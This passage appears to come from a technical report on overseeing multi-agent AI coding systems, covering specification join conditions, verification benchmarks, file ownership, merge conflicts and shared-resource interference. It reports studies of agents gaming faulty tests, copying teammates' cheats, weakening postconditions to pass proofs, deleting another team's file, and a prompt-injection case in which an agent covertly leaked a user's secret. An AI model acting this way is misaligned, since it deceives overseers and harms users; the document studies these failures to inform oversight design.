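- Q2: given an amount a in decimal euros, shipping returns the total a + d(a).
- R: the checkout passes pricing's number to shipping and displays shipping's number as euros.
- G: the checkout displays p + d(p).

A customer places an order for 20 euros. Pricing returns the amount in cents, as 2000. Shipping treats this as 2,000 euros, which is above the free-shipping threshold, and adds no fee. The checkout displays a total of 2,000 euros instead of 24.90.

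Both local specifications hold. Agent P's tests confirm that pricing returns whole cents. Agent S wrote its tests in euros, and they confirm that 20 becomes 24.90 and 60 stays 60. A type checker may also miss the mistake, because both sides may be typed only as numbers. The mistake appears when the overseer combines Q1, Q2 and R, which together imply that the checkout displays 100p + d(100p). This differs from p + d(p) for every order that costs anything.

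No agent interfered with another here, unlike in the earlier example, where agent P converted the config file to cents. The two specifications disagreed before either agent started, so locks, brokers and sandboxes can't prevent the failure. A sandbox may make it more likely, because agent S can't look in `pricing/` to find out what the numbers there mean.

To repair the specifications, the orchestrator can replace Q2:

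- New Q2: given a whole number c of cents, shipping returns the total in euros, c/100 + d(c/100).

Pricing returns 100p, so c is 100p and the checkout displays p + d(p), as G requires. The order for 20 euros now comes to 24.90. Agent S has to change its code and the overseer has to repeat its local check, but the check of agent P remains valid. Somebody also has to search the frame for other code that calls shipping. If the confirmation email still passes euros, it will show the customer a total of 5.10.

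Writing down G also requires deciding whether the free-shipping threshold applies to the price charged or the list price, and only the owner can say which was intended. The choice matters for the item listed at 49.98 euros, which now costs 50.00. If p is the price charged, the item ships free. If the owner wanted the threshold to apply to the list price, even the repaired specifications fail the join condition.

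For some goals, no set of local postconditions is enough, because some properties belong only to the whole. For example, parts that are each harmless can add up to something harmful.

### Functions that verify alone

When every specification is formal, a program can also check how the parts fit together. Dafny is a programming language in which specifications are written alongside the code, and its verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. In one test from *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), a model writes a small component. The checking program combines three modules, has Dafny verify every proof obligation in the combined program, then compiles it and runs it on fixed examples. It rejects submissions that add their own assumptions or axioms, which could let wrong code pass.

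*Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) tested whether language models can write specifications that fit together in this way. Its benchmark, DafnyCOMP, has 400 programs of two to five functions. In 300 of them, the functions form a chain in which each function's output is the next one's input. The other 100 have branching structures. In a chain, each function's postcondition has to imply the next function's precondition, which is a join condition for work done in sequence.

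The 2025 version of the paper describes how the researchers built the chains:

1. They took 1,847 fairly complicated Python functions, each with one input and one output, from a collection of programming puzzles.
2. They joined functions whose inputs and outputs had compatible types, ran tests on the results, and kept 1,200 programs.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 translated these into Dafny a fragment at a time, with up to ten rounds of corrections from the verifier. This produced 564 verified programs, from which the researchers chose 300.
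4. They deleted the specification at the head of every function, including its precondition, its postcondition and the lists of what it may read and modify.

A model then had to write specifications that would allow the whole program to be verified. On earlier benchmarks of single functions, models had success rates above 58%. On DafnyCOMP's chains, the best model succeeded on 2% of the programs within eight attempts, and most models stayed below 1%.

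Some of this drop would happen even if joining functions added no difficulty. The chains have 3.2 functions on average, and a model with an independent 58% chance on each function would verify about 17% of such programs. The functions are also harder than those in the older benchmarks. But 2% is so far below 17% that the connections between functions probably account for part of the gap.

The 2025 version sorts 900 failures by cause:

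| Fault | Share of failures | Example |
| :- | -: | :- |
| The specification is too weak, too strong or inconsistent for the rest of the program | 39.2% | A postcondition omits a fact that the next function needs |
| The specification or proof contradicts the code | 21.7% | A model asserted that 0 is at least 1 |
| The proof loses its thread over several steps | 14.1% | A condition on a loop stops being true as the loop repeats |
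| Other, including syntax errors and timeouts | 25.0% | The verifier runs out of time |

The largest group contains the failures most like the shop's. In one program, a function called `digitSum` correctly adds up the digits of a number, but its specification doesn't state that the result is never negative. The next function requires a non-negative input. Both functions are correct, but the verifier rejects the program because it can't derive the second function's precondition from the first one's postcondition. Unlike the shop's program, this one is correct and only the proof fails. An overseer who insists on the join condition will sometimes reject good work until somebody strengthens a postcondition.

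Models have improved a lot since these tests. The best single-model score on DafnyBench, an older benchmark, rose from about 68% to about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). In *SkillForge*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 feedback from the verifier and verified 91.6% of 178 tasks. Those tasks mostly involve one component, so they don't measure how well models join components. Even so, DafnyCOMP's scores are a poor guide to current models, and its list of faults is more useful to an overseer.

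The benchmark's construction also suggests how much feedback matters. Claude Sonnet 4 produced verified programs in 47% of its attempts when it worked fragment by fragment with corrections from the verifier. In the 2025 test, the same model restored the specifications of only about 3% of the finished programs in eight attempts. The tasks differ, since the model could also adjust the code during translation, but the gap suggests that an orchestrator should test specifications against each other before any subagent starts work.

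### Checks written by the planner

Most tasks for agents have no formal specification. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the orchestrator write an executable substitute. In the paper's system, VeriMAP, the orchestrator is a planning model that divides a task into subtasks and gives every input and output a name and a fixed format. It also writes checks for each subtask, either as short Python programs or as instructions to a reviewing model. The subagents never see the overall task. If a result fails any check, the subagent tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planning model makes a new plan.

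The planner has information about what later subtasks need, so it can use it in an earlier subtask's check. In the shop example, it could have written a check that pricing's output is in the unit that shipping requires.

The researchers compared VeriMAP with two systems of the same kind. One had no checks, and the other used a reviewing model to judge each result against the subtask's instruction. GPT-4.1 planned the subtasks, and the cheaper GPT-4o mini carried them out. The table gives the percentage of correct final results.

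| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 alone | Several agents, no checks | General reviewer | Planner's checks |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

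The planner's checks beat the general reviewer by about 12 points on both the harder programs and competition mathematics. Much of that advantage came from replanning better after a failure. When the researchers allowed only one plan, the gap shrank to about 3 points on the programs and 8 on the mathematics. The gain over GPT-4.1 working alone was only 0.4 points on competition mathematics.

With two other planning models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the planner's checks again beat the general reviewer on four of the five benchmarks. On MultiHopRAG, they scored 10 and 14 points lower. The checks for that benchmark were almost all written instructions, because Python can't easily test whether an answer about a news story is right. VeriMAP therefore seems to work best where the planner can turn a requirement into a program.

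In an example from competition mathematics, the planner's check caught an error that a general reviewer missed. The task was to find a value of x that never solves a certain equation, whatever the value of a constant a. A subagent solved the equation for a, got a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and gave both values as answers. But −2 solves the original equation for every a. The general reviewer looked only at the fraction and approved both answers. The planner's check substituted each answer into the original equation and rejected −2.

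That check caught the mistake because it referred back to the goal. However, nothing in VeriMAP establishes that passing every check means the goal has been met. The planner writes both the plan and the checks, so if it misinterprets the task, the subagents may pass every check and still produce the wrong result.

The checks also passed a wrong result in about 2% of HumanEval tasks, 23% of BigCodeBench-Hard tasks and 55% of Olympiads problems. The general reviewer passed a wrong result in 72% of BigCodeBench-Hard tasks. Since the results in the other 28% were correct, it seems to have approved everything. The planner's checks were stricter, but they also rejected correct results in 22% of those tasks.

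### When the local check is a test or a review

Tests and reviews don't prove a triple, so the overseer's conclusion about the whole is only probable, and it becomes less probable as the number of parts grows.

Suppose one part in ten has a fault, the local check misses one fault in five, and the agents repair every fault it catches. Each part then has a 2% chance of a hidden fault. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one hidden fault in 20 parts is

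1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

With 30 parts, the chance that at least one has a hidden fault is about 45%. To lower that chance to 5% for 20 parts, the overseer would need checks that leave hidden faults in only about 0.26% of parts.

The join condition may rely on all 20 postconditions, so a single false one can remove the guarantee. Testing the combined result can catch some of these faults. For example, one 20-euro order at the merged checkout would have exposed the shop's mistake.

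### Why one shared model makes errors dependent

Errors are unlikely to be independent if all 20 subagents run on the same model and receive instructions from the same orchestrator. Copies of one model have the same knowledge gaps and tend to read an ambiguous sentence the same way. If the orchestrator's instructions don't specify a unit, most of the subagents may guess the same wrong one.

Dependence between parts can raise or lower the chance that a job contains a hidden fault. The average stays at 0.4 hidden faults per job, which is 20 times 2%. If the faults always occur together, only 2% of jobs have any, but those jobs have 20 each. If they never occur together, 40% of jobs have exactly one. The 33% figure lies between these extremes, and an overseer who doesn't know how the errors are related can rely only on the upper limit of 40%.

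Dependence between reviewers does more harm. If a second reviewer independently misses one in five of the faults the first reviewer missed, the chance of a hidden fault falls to 0.4% per part and to about 8% for 20 parts. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same faults, the chance for 20 parts stays at 33%. The same applies when a model reviews its own work and repeats the misunderstanding that caused the fault.

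Agents can also copy errors from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, did so in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of each member's submissions. Of the agents who saw only honest work in the record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted.

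Agents didn't need to communicate to make the same error. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents with an empty record received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record but without the sentence. One sentence from an orchestrator can therefore raise the error rate of every subagent, even if each works in its own sandbox.

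Catching the cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, even though the record nearly always marked that cheat as rejected. An orchestrator should therefore probably hide rejected work from the other agents. The choice of model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show how cheating spreads better than how often it starts.

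### Agents that cheat on their checks

The 2% estimate assumed honest mistakes. An agent that cheats is trying to pass the check, so its faults are more likely than honest mistakes to go undetected. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported how often each of 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. The estimates are rough, and the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

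If 20 subagents cheated independently at these rates, at least one would cheat in about 15% of jobs with GPT-6.2 Astra and 81% with Gemini 4 Neon. Real jobs may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than scenarios designed to measure cheating, but measurements can also miss it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, treats the rates from its own evaluations as lower bounds because its automated monitor may overlook some cases.

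A similar problem can occur with formal proofs. Liu, Peng and colleagues point out that models often weaken a postcondition until the proof is trivial. The local check then succeeds, but the join condition may fail because the weaker postcondition no longer supports the goal. *SkillForge* therefore forbids the model from changing the specification while it writes the code.

Ownership can prevent some kinds of cheating. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a large file another team was still using. A broker that recorded the file's owner would have blocked the deletion. If the overseer also owns the specifications, the tests and the test runner, a subagent can't rewrite them to pass. It can still write code that recognises a visible test and returns the expected answer, as Vaid's agents did, so the overseer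 should keep some tests hidden from the subagents.

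## How well real tasks divide

Ownership reduces the overseer's work only if a task splits into parts that use different resources. If two agents both need the checkout page, they have to take turns or share it, and sharing requires extra checks. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often agents' changes conflict. Most compared only the files that agents edited, which are only part of a footprint.

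### Textual, build and semantic conflicts

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict between two changes that are each correct alone.

| Conflict | What goes wrong | In the online shop | Does ownership of edited files prevent it? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Textual | Git can't combine the edits | Both agents change the free-shipping threshold in the config file | Yes, if the agents start from the same version |
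| Build | The edits merge, but the result doesn't compile or fails automatic code checks | Agent P adds a required argument to a function in `pricing/`, while agent S writes a call to the old version in `shipping/` | No |
| Semantic | The result compiles but behaves wrongly | Pricing returns cents, and shipping treats them as euros | No |

Reserving what agents read, as well as what they write, would prevent more mistakes. If agent S needed a share of the permission for agent P's function before writing a call to it, agent P could not change that function until agent S had finished. But no reservation would prevent the mistake with cents and euros, which is a failure of the join condition.

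### Conflicts between agents' pull requests

The largest study covers only textual conflicts. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, started with 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents and kept the 142,652 that nobody had merged. They managed to test 107,026 of these by merging each with its target branch, and Git reported a conflict in 27.67% of them. The rate ranged from about 15% for GitHub Copilot to about 32% for OpenAI Codex.

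Small changes conflicted less often. The conflict rate was about 10% in the group with a median of 2 changed lines and nearly 30% in the group with a median of 25. It levelled off at 32% to 33% for larger changes.

The overall rate probably overstates how often agents' pull requests conflict in general. A conflict can keep a pull request from being merged, and the longer a pull request stays open, the more time others have to change the same code. The study also doesn't show whether the conflicting change came from an agent or a person.

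Xu and colleagues tested whether agents' pull requests conflict with each other. Of the 33,596 pull requests they collected, 79.4% were open at the same time as another one from an agent. They sampled 747 such pairs, limiting how many came from any one repository, and were able to attempt the merge for 716. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of pairs from the same product, such as two from Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs from different products.

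The difference between products may not be real. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) followed up in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* by looking at the 60 repositories that had pairs of both kinds. The rates were 28% and 43%, a gap that chance could explain.

Source code made up 84.4% of the conflicting files and dependency lists only 3.9%, so an orchestrator couldn't avoid most conflicts just by keeping shared configuration files for itself. In 57.6% of the conflicts, both agents had edited the same part of a file. In another 26.8%, one had deleted a file that the other had changed, and in 15.1%, both had created a file with the same name. Ownership has to cover deletions and new file names to prevent the last two kinds.

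### How often agents edit the same files

Subramanian and colleagues also compared the lists of edited files for 577,045 pairs of pull requests that were open at the same time. Only 7.38% of the pairs shared a file, and a third of those overlapped only in files such as documentation and configuration. In most pairs, therefore, each pull request could have had exclusive ownership of the files it edited.

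Larger teams are much less likely to avoid overlap entirely. If each pair of agents had an independent 7.38% chance of overlapping, five agents would all have separate files about 46% of the time. With thirty agents, about 32 of the 435 pairs would overlap. Parts of a single task may overlap more often than this, since most of the pairs in the study were probably unrelated pieces of work.

Separate files don't guarantee separate tasks either. Among 6,945 pairs with nearly identical titles, 79.6% had no edited file in common. Two agents may have been solving the same problem in different files, and file ownership would have let both continue.

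In 79 of the 167 conflicts in the merge tests, the two agents had edited entirely different files. This can happen when agents start from different versions. Suppose agent S starts from Monday's version of the shop and edits `shipping/rates.py`. On Tuesday a person changes the same lines in the main version. Agent P then starts from the new version and edits only `pricing/`. Its branch contains the person's change, so merging it with agent S's branch causes a conflict in `shipping/rates.py`, which agent P never edited. Subramanian and colleagues could rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting version, and all 48 then merged cleanly. An orchestrator can avoid these conflicts by starting all its agents from the same version.

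File ownership also separates some changes that git could merge. Among 5,936 pairs of accepted pull requests that edited the same source files, only 21.1% had a textual conflict. Some of the others may have had build or semantic conflicts, which this test could not detect.

Subramanian and colleagues simulated different schedules for 19,397 real pull requests in 97 repositories to estimate the downside of keeping overlapping work apart. The scheduler delayed a pull request if it predicted an overlap with one already in progress.

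| Schedule | Overlaps avoided | Extra time to finish all the work |
| :- | -: | -: |
| One pull request at a time | 100% | 167% |
| Delay overlaps, with perfect knowledge of the files | 100% | 33% |
| Delay overlaps, with files predicted at the start | 92% | 65% |

Across the repositories, exclusive ownership of files would have made the work take a median of a third longer, even with perfect knowledge of what each agent would edit. With imperfect predictions, the median increase was twice as large.

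### Merges that never fail

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) avoided merge failures by having agents edit one shared document, as people do in an online editor. The document was a *conflict-free replicated data type* (CRDT), which combines simultaneous edits by fixed rules so that every copy ends up with the same text. One agent wrote an outline with placeholders, and up to five others claimed the placeholders and filled them in. No two agents could hold the same placeholder.

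Pugachev ran this system 600 times on six small web applications, half the time in parallel and half in sequence. No merge failed. But Pugachev inspected 60 of the runs and estimated that 5% to 10% had semantic conflicts, such as two declarations of the same name or mismatched types. Under Xu and colleagues' definitions, many of these would be build conflicts.

This estimate is rough because 5% to 10% of 60 runs is only three to six runs. Pugachev also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average out to 5% to 10%. The inspection shows that such conflicts occur without merge failures, but it doesn't reliably measure how often.

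*AgentRoom* also used a CRDT and found that without further coordination, agents "converge on bytes but not on intent". Its improvements came from letting agents claim files, announce progress and look up what others were doing.

Pugachev's tasks also differed in how much their parts depended on each other. Parallel work was 21.1% faster for a tic-tac-toe game, in which few placeholders relied on state that another set up. It was 39.4% slower for an animated display of algorithms, in which more than half of them did. But the parallel agents wrote almost three times as much code for the display, which probably explains part of the slowdown.

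### CooperBench's pairs of agents

*CooperBench*, published in January 2026, deliberately uses features that were likely to collide. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents each add one feature to the same version of a library. They work in separate copies and can message each other. Every group of features has a joint solution, written to confirm that the features are compatible. The separate reference solutions conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks.

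Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent given both features. On 46 tasks from three of the groups, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly improve success. Agents that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, and the others had them in 51.5%. Runs without conflicts also contained more references to specific files and lines. In some successful runs, agents divided up files or ranges of lines, which is an informal kind of ownership. But one pair agreed exactly who would edit which lines and still failed, because they never discussed what values their code should use.

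Agents also ignored what they learned from messages. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the whole section anyway, including the first agent's part.

Newer systems score much higher. In *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents responded to repeated problems by proposing rules, such as requiring a review before anyone merges a change to an interface. A program then enforced the rules the team adopted. After excluding 183 broken pairs of tasks, *Relic* reports success on 371 of the remaining 469, or 79.1%. The January scores included those pairs and came from older models, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

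In a smaller comparison that used the same model for every set-up, a single agent succeeded on 26 of 47 task pairs and two agents using Relic succeeded on 28. Ordinary pairs of agents did worse than the single agent. Relic's lead over the single agent is too small to show that two agents are better than one, but its rules seem to have removed the usual disadvantage of dividing the work.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

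*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a much larger project at Anthropic, in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor.

The project had no orchestrator. Each agent worked in its own copy of the repository and chose its own tasks. To claim one, it added a text file such as `parse_if_statement.txt` to a shared directory. If two agents claimed the same task, git made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and removed its claim.

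These locks covered tasks but not source files, so two agents with different tasks could edit the same code. Merge conflicts were frequent, although Carlini reports that the agents could resolve them. Each resolution could have invalidated an earlier local check.

Sixteen agents building a compiler could easily divide the work while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. They then moved on to the Linux kernel, which was effectively one huge test. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

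Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler that could already build the kernel:

1. A test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC.
2. If the kernel worked, the selected files hadn't exposed a bug.
3. If it failed, the program switched some of the selected files back to GCC to narrow down the cause.

Different agents could now work on bugs that showed up in different kernel files. But using GCC didn't divide the compiler's own source code, so two agents with different bugs might still have needed to edit the same function. *Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, uses the project to argue that "fix the compiler" isn't a proper division of work, and recommends giving each agent a separate failure, component or set of files.

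Some pairs of kernel files failed together even after the compiler could handle each file separately. Finding these pairs required *delta debugging*, a method that repeatedly shrinks a failing set to isolate the cause. Late in the project, agents also began to break existing features when they added new ones. Carlini made the automatic tests stricter to prevent this, but new features and fixes still often caused failures as the compiler neared the limit of what the model could do.

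### Whole programs built with subagents

Coding products now let an agent decide how to divide a task. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested this in November with OpenAI's Codex, using 30 tasks drawn at random from each of two benchmarks in which agents build a whole program or library. NL2Repo provides only a written specification. ProgramBench also provides a working copy of the program that the agent can run, but not its source code.

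In one set-up, an agent worked alone. In the other, it could start up to 20 subagents that all used the same directory. The scores are the average percentage of hidden tests that the finished programs passed.

| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost compared with one agent |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 70.6 | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 times |
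| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | 2.6 times |

Subagents added about 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. One task accounted for more than half of the largest gain. The single agent did as well or better at equal cost.

The gains on ProgramBench were larger for hard tasks, but dividing the work wasn't the only reason. On one hard task, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests and a team passed 77%. The single agent passed 75% when its prompt included one more sentence telling it to examine the working copy first. Much of the team's advantage on that task probably came from more thorough checking.

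The two benchmarks also show how the type of test affects parallel work. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, and after five minutes teams had passed 47.2% of them, compared with 16.9% for single agents. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until somebody has written the file that connects the modules, and teams had no early lead there.

### Modular code and its weak points

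Lyu, Yin and Zhang also ran three hard tasks for many hours. In these runs, exclusive file ownership existed only as a written instruction to the main agent to give each subagent its own files and never let two subagents write to the same one.

The teams wrote more modular code. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the median team program had 20 files, while the median single-agent program had one. On one task, the single agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team spread its code over 22. The difference was smaller with GPT-6.1 Sol, whose single agents wrote a median of 21 files compared with the teams' 26. Having more files could make later work easier to divide, because an orchestrator could assign smaller units.

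Separate files did not protect code that every part depended on. In 15 of the 22 team failures that the researchers could explain, an agent had changed code that all input passes through, and the new version rejected valid input for other features. Single agents made the same mistake in 15 of their 27 explained failures. Two of the 30 long team runs ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of the 38 long single-agent runs.

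In one failure, the main agent added a check to a compiler for Solidity, a programming language. The check rejected any text string followed by a line break. Every line that imports another file has this form, so imports stopped working. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and did not notice the failure. Ownership can't prevent such a failure if the main agent is the rightful owner of the code it breaks. It would help only if the other parts held read permissions that blocked the change.

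In another example, a team built an interpreter for the language Lua. The main agent wrote the core, and nine subagents each wrote one of the standard libraries. The single agent's program passed 76 tests that the team's failed. Of these, 69 needed access to the interpreter's call stack, its record of which functions are running. Two of the libraries depended on that access, but although the subagents' files were separate, no agent had the job of writing the interface to provide it.

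### Which tasks suit ownership

The best sign that ownership will fit a task is a separate test for each part. The compiler team worked well while every agent had a different failing test, but got stuck when they all had the same one. Small changes are also safer, judging by the pull requests.

The interfaces between the parts should also be settled before the agents start. In an example from UT Austin, one task defines an interface, and agents write the parser and the documentation only after that task is complete. In the shop, the orchestrator should decide whether prices are in cents or euros before agents P and S begin. If it can't decide until one of them has explored the code, the other should wait.

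Shared code is a warning sign, even if only one agent edits it. Under UT Austin's test, neither of two tasks may write to anything the other reads or writes. According to its slides, agents working on different files can still depend on each other through a shared rule that is changing. An orchestrator can look for such dependencies before dividing the work. The system in *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) has a model predict how the planned files will depend on each other, then gives closely connected files to the same agent. According to Nikolaev, this improved accuracy, cost and speed when few dependencies crossed between agents.

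Directory and repository boundaries are less reliable. *WideSWE* (2026) tested agents on 120 real tasks that required changes in several repositories, and the best set-up succeeded on 42.5%. Handling the repositories independently recovered some changes that agents otherwise missed, but it didn't raise the overall success rate. Agents that worked on the repositories together could use information from one to make and check changes in another.

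When tasks depend closely on each other, running them in sequence may work better. Mediratta and colleagues tested this on their contradictory pairs, in which both requests need changes to the same code. With Claude Opus 4.8, success rose from 16% for parallel agents to 54% when the second agent started from the first one's finished work. Token use was almost the same. But in 23% of these handoffs, the second agent overwrote much of the first one's work, so the overseer would have to check the first agent's postcondition again at the end.

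## Channels and effects that ownership does not record

Even when a task divides cleanly, the agents often run on one machine, use the same outside accounts and report to the same orchestrator. A list of owned files leaves all of this out. A proof covers only the state that its model describes, so if the model includes files but not disk space, the proof doesn't cover what happens to one agent when another fills the disk they share.

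This limit applies even to seL4, an operating-system kernel (the program that controls which other programs may use the memory and devices) with unusually thorough proofs. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, proves an upper bound on what each program running on seL4 can write. Like a frame, the bound shows what a component leaves unchanged without anyone reading the component's code, which could be a copy of Linux with millions of lines. An overseer would like the same assurance about an agent, whose language model nobody can verify.

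A separate seL4 proof covers confidentiality, which means that programs can't learn what they have no right to read. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, this proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The proof about writes doesn't need this assumption. The Foundation knows that the model leaves some channels out, so the confidentiality proof rules out leaks only through the channels in the model. For instance, *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out that the verification has no concept of time.

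### Shared capacity

Suppose agents P and S work in separate sandboxes on a machine with 30 GB of free disk space. P's tests write 29 GB of logs in its own sandbox. S then tries to save 2 GB of sample orders, and the operating system returns a "disk full" error. If S's test script ignores the error, it runs on only half the orders, even though neither agent has touched the other's files.

Other kinds of capacity cause similar trouble:

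- **Ports.** Programs on a machine receive network requests at numbered ports. If the sandboxes share a network, both agents may try to run a test copy of the shop on port 8000. Agent P's copy starts first and agent S's fails to start. Agent S's tests then connect to agent P's copy and report on code that S didn't write.
- **Rate limits.** The carrier accepts 60 price requests a minute from the shop's account. Agent P's checkout tests use all 60, the carrier refuses agent S's requests, and S wrongly concludes that the carrier doesn't deliver to those addresses.
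- **Caches.** A shared cache stores test results under the name of each test. If both agents have a test called `test_total`, agent S may receive the result of agent P's version.

A verifier can handle a full disk by modeling every write as either succeeding or returning "disk full", without specifying the cause. The frame rule remains sound, but agent S's proof must cover both results.

The other reply is to make capacity an owned resource. Engineers working on Multics, an early multi-user operating system, had to prevent programs from learning about each other through shared resources. Loepere (1984) reports in *Covert Channel Analysis* that by far the most common problem was that one program could use up something the whole system needed. The usual solution was to give each program an exclusive share in advance, such as a disk quota, with the quotas adding up to no more than the disk's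 capacity.

As with affine token budgets, fixed shares can waste capacity that a shared pool would use. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove that the total drawn from such a pool can't exceed its limit if each check and reservation happen in one indivisible step. Separate limits don't enforce a total limit of one flight, since two agents that may each buy one can together buy two. But a pool doesn't guarantee any particular agent its share, and a refusal reveals that other agents have used the rest.

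### Writes that set off other changes

Many repositories have a build service that reacts to every change. Suppose that whenever somebody uploads a change to `shipping/`, the service builds the shop, installs it on a trial server and reloads the test database. Agent S uploads a new version of `shipping/rates.py`, which it owns. The service reloads the database and deletes the sample products that agent P is using, but the list of files agent S changed contains only `shipping/rates.py`.

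In separation logic, this is an error in the upload's specification. The upload's footprint includes the trial server and the database, so a triple that mentions only `shipping/` is false.

Wei and Xiong propose giving agents permission for effects instead of tools. Each call has an *effect contract*, a list of everything the call might do, including changes to other people's systems. A broker compares the contract with the agent's permissions before allowing the call. In the shop, the contract for an upload would include reloading the test database, so the broker would refuse agent S's upload while agent P owned the sample products.

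Wei and Xiong prove that no effect can fall outside an agent's permissions if every contract is complete and every effect passes through a check of the call's contract against those permissions. Any effect that occurs is in the contract, and the check has confirmed that everything in the contract is permitted.

The first condition is hard to meet. For an outside service, somebody has to write the contract from documentation, code analysis and observed behaviour, and a mistake breaks the guarantee without warning. The service may also start forwarding data elsewhere while its interface stays the same. Wei and Xiong therefore tie each contract to one version of the service and refuse calls that have no known contract, which also blocks some harmless calls. If a service's effects can't be matched to particular arguments, the contract has to list every effect the operation could have. Wei and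 Xiong have specified this system but haven't measured how it works in practice.

For the shop, it is simpler for the orchestrator to turn off automatic builds on the agents' branches and run one build itself after merging them.

### Text that influences its next reader

Suppose agent S reads agent P's finished code and finds the comment "round every amount to 5 cents". Agent P meant only prices, but agent S also rounds the carrier's rates, so a delivery that should cost 4.92 euros costs 4.90. Agent S had permission to read the file and changed only its own code.

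Read permission covers access to the text but not what the reader does with it. An ordinary program uses a value only in the ways its code specifies, while a language model may treat any sentence as an instruction. The local check can catch this mistake because agent S's postcondition requires customers to pay the carrier's rate. It would miss a comment that led agent S to make a bad choice the specification didn't cover. Reports have the same kind of influence, since an overseer who reads "all edge cases tested" may examine the code less carefully.

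In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent will read. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that held a user's secret reference number and had agreed not to send it anywhere. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained instructions to open a second web address that included the number, and not to mention doing so. The agent complied, and its answer gave only the opening hours.

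Narrow permissions limit the damage. Wei and Xiong show that under the same two conditions, text can influence which permitted effects occur but can't add new ones. If an agent may send a summary only to Alice, a document containing the instruction "also copy Bob" can't change who receives it, because the broker refuses the second message. If the agent may send the summary to both Alice and Bob, the document can determine whether Bob gets a copy.

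### Why separate files do not keep secrets

Disjoint ownership is designed to protect integrity, so that one agent's work doesn't damage another's. An overseer may also need secrecy, which is a different goal, to protect customers' data or to hide tests from the agents whose work those tests will check.

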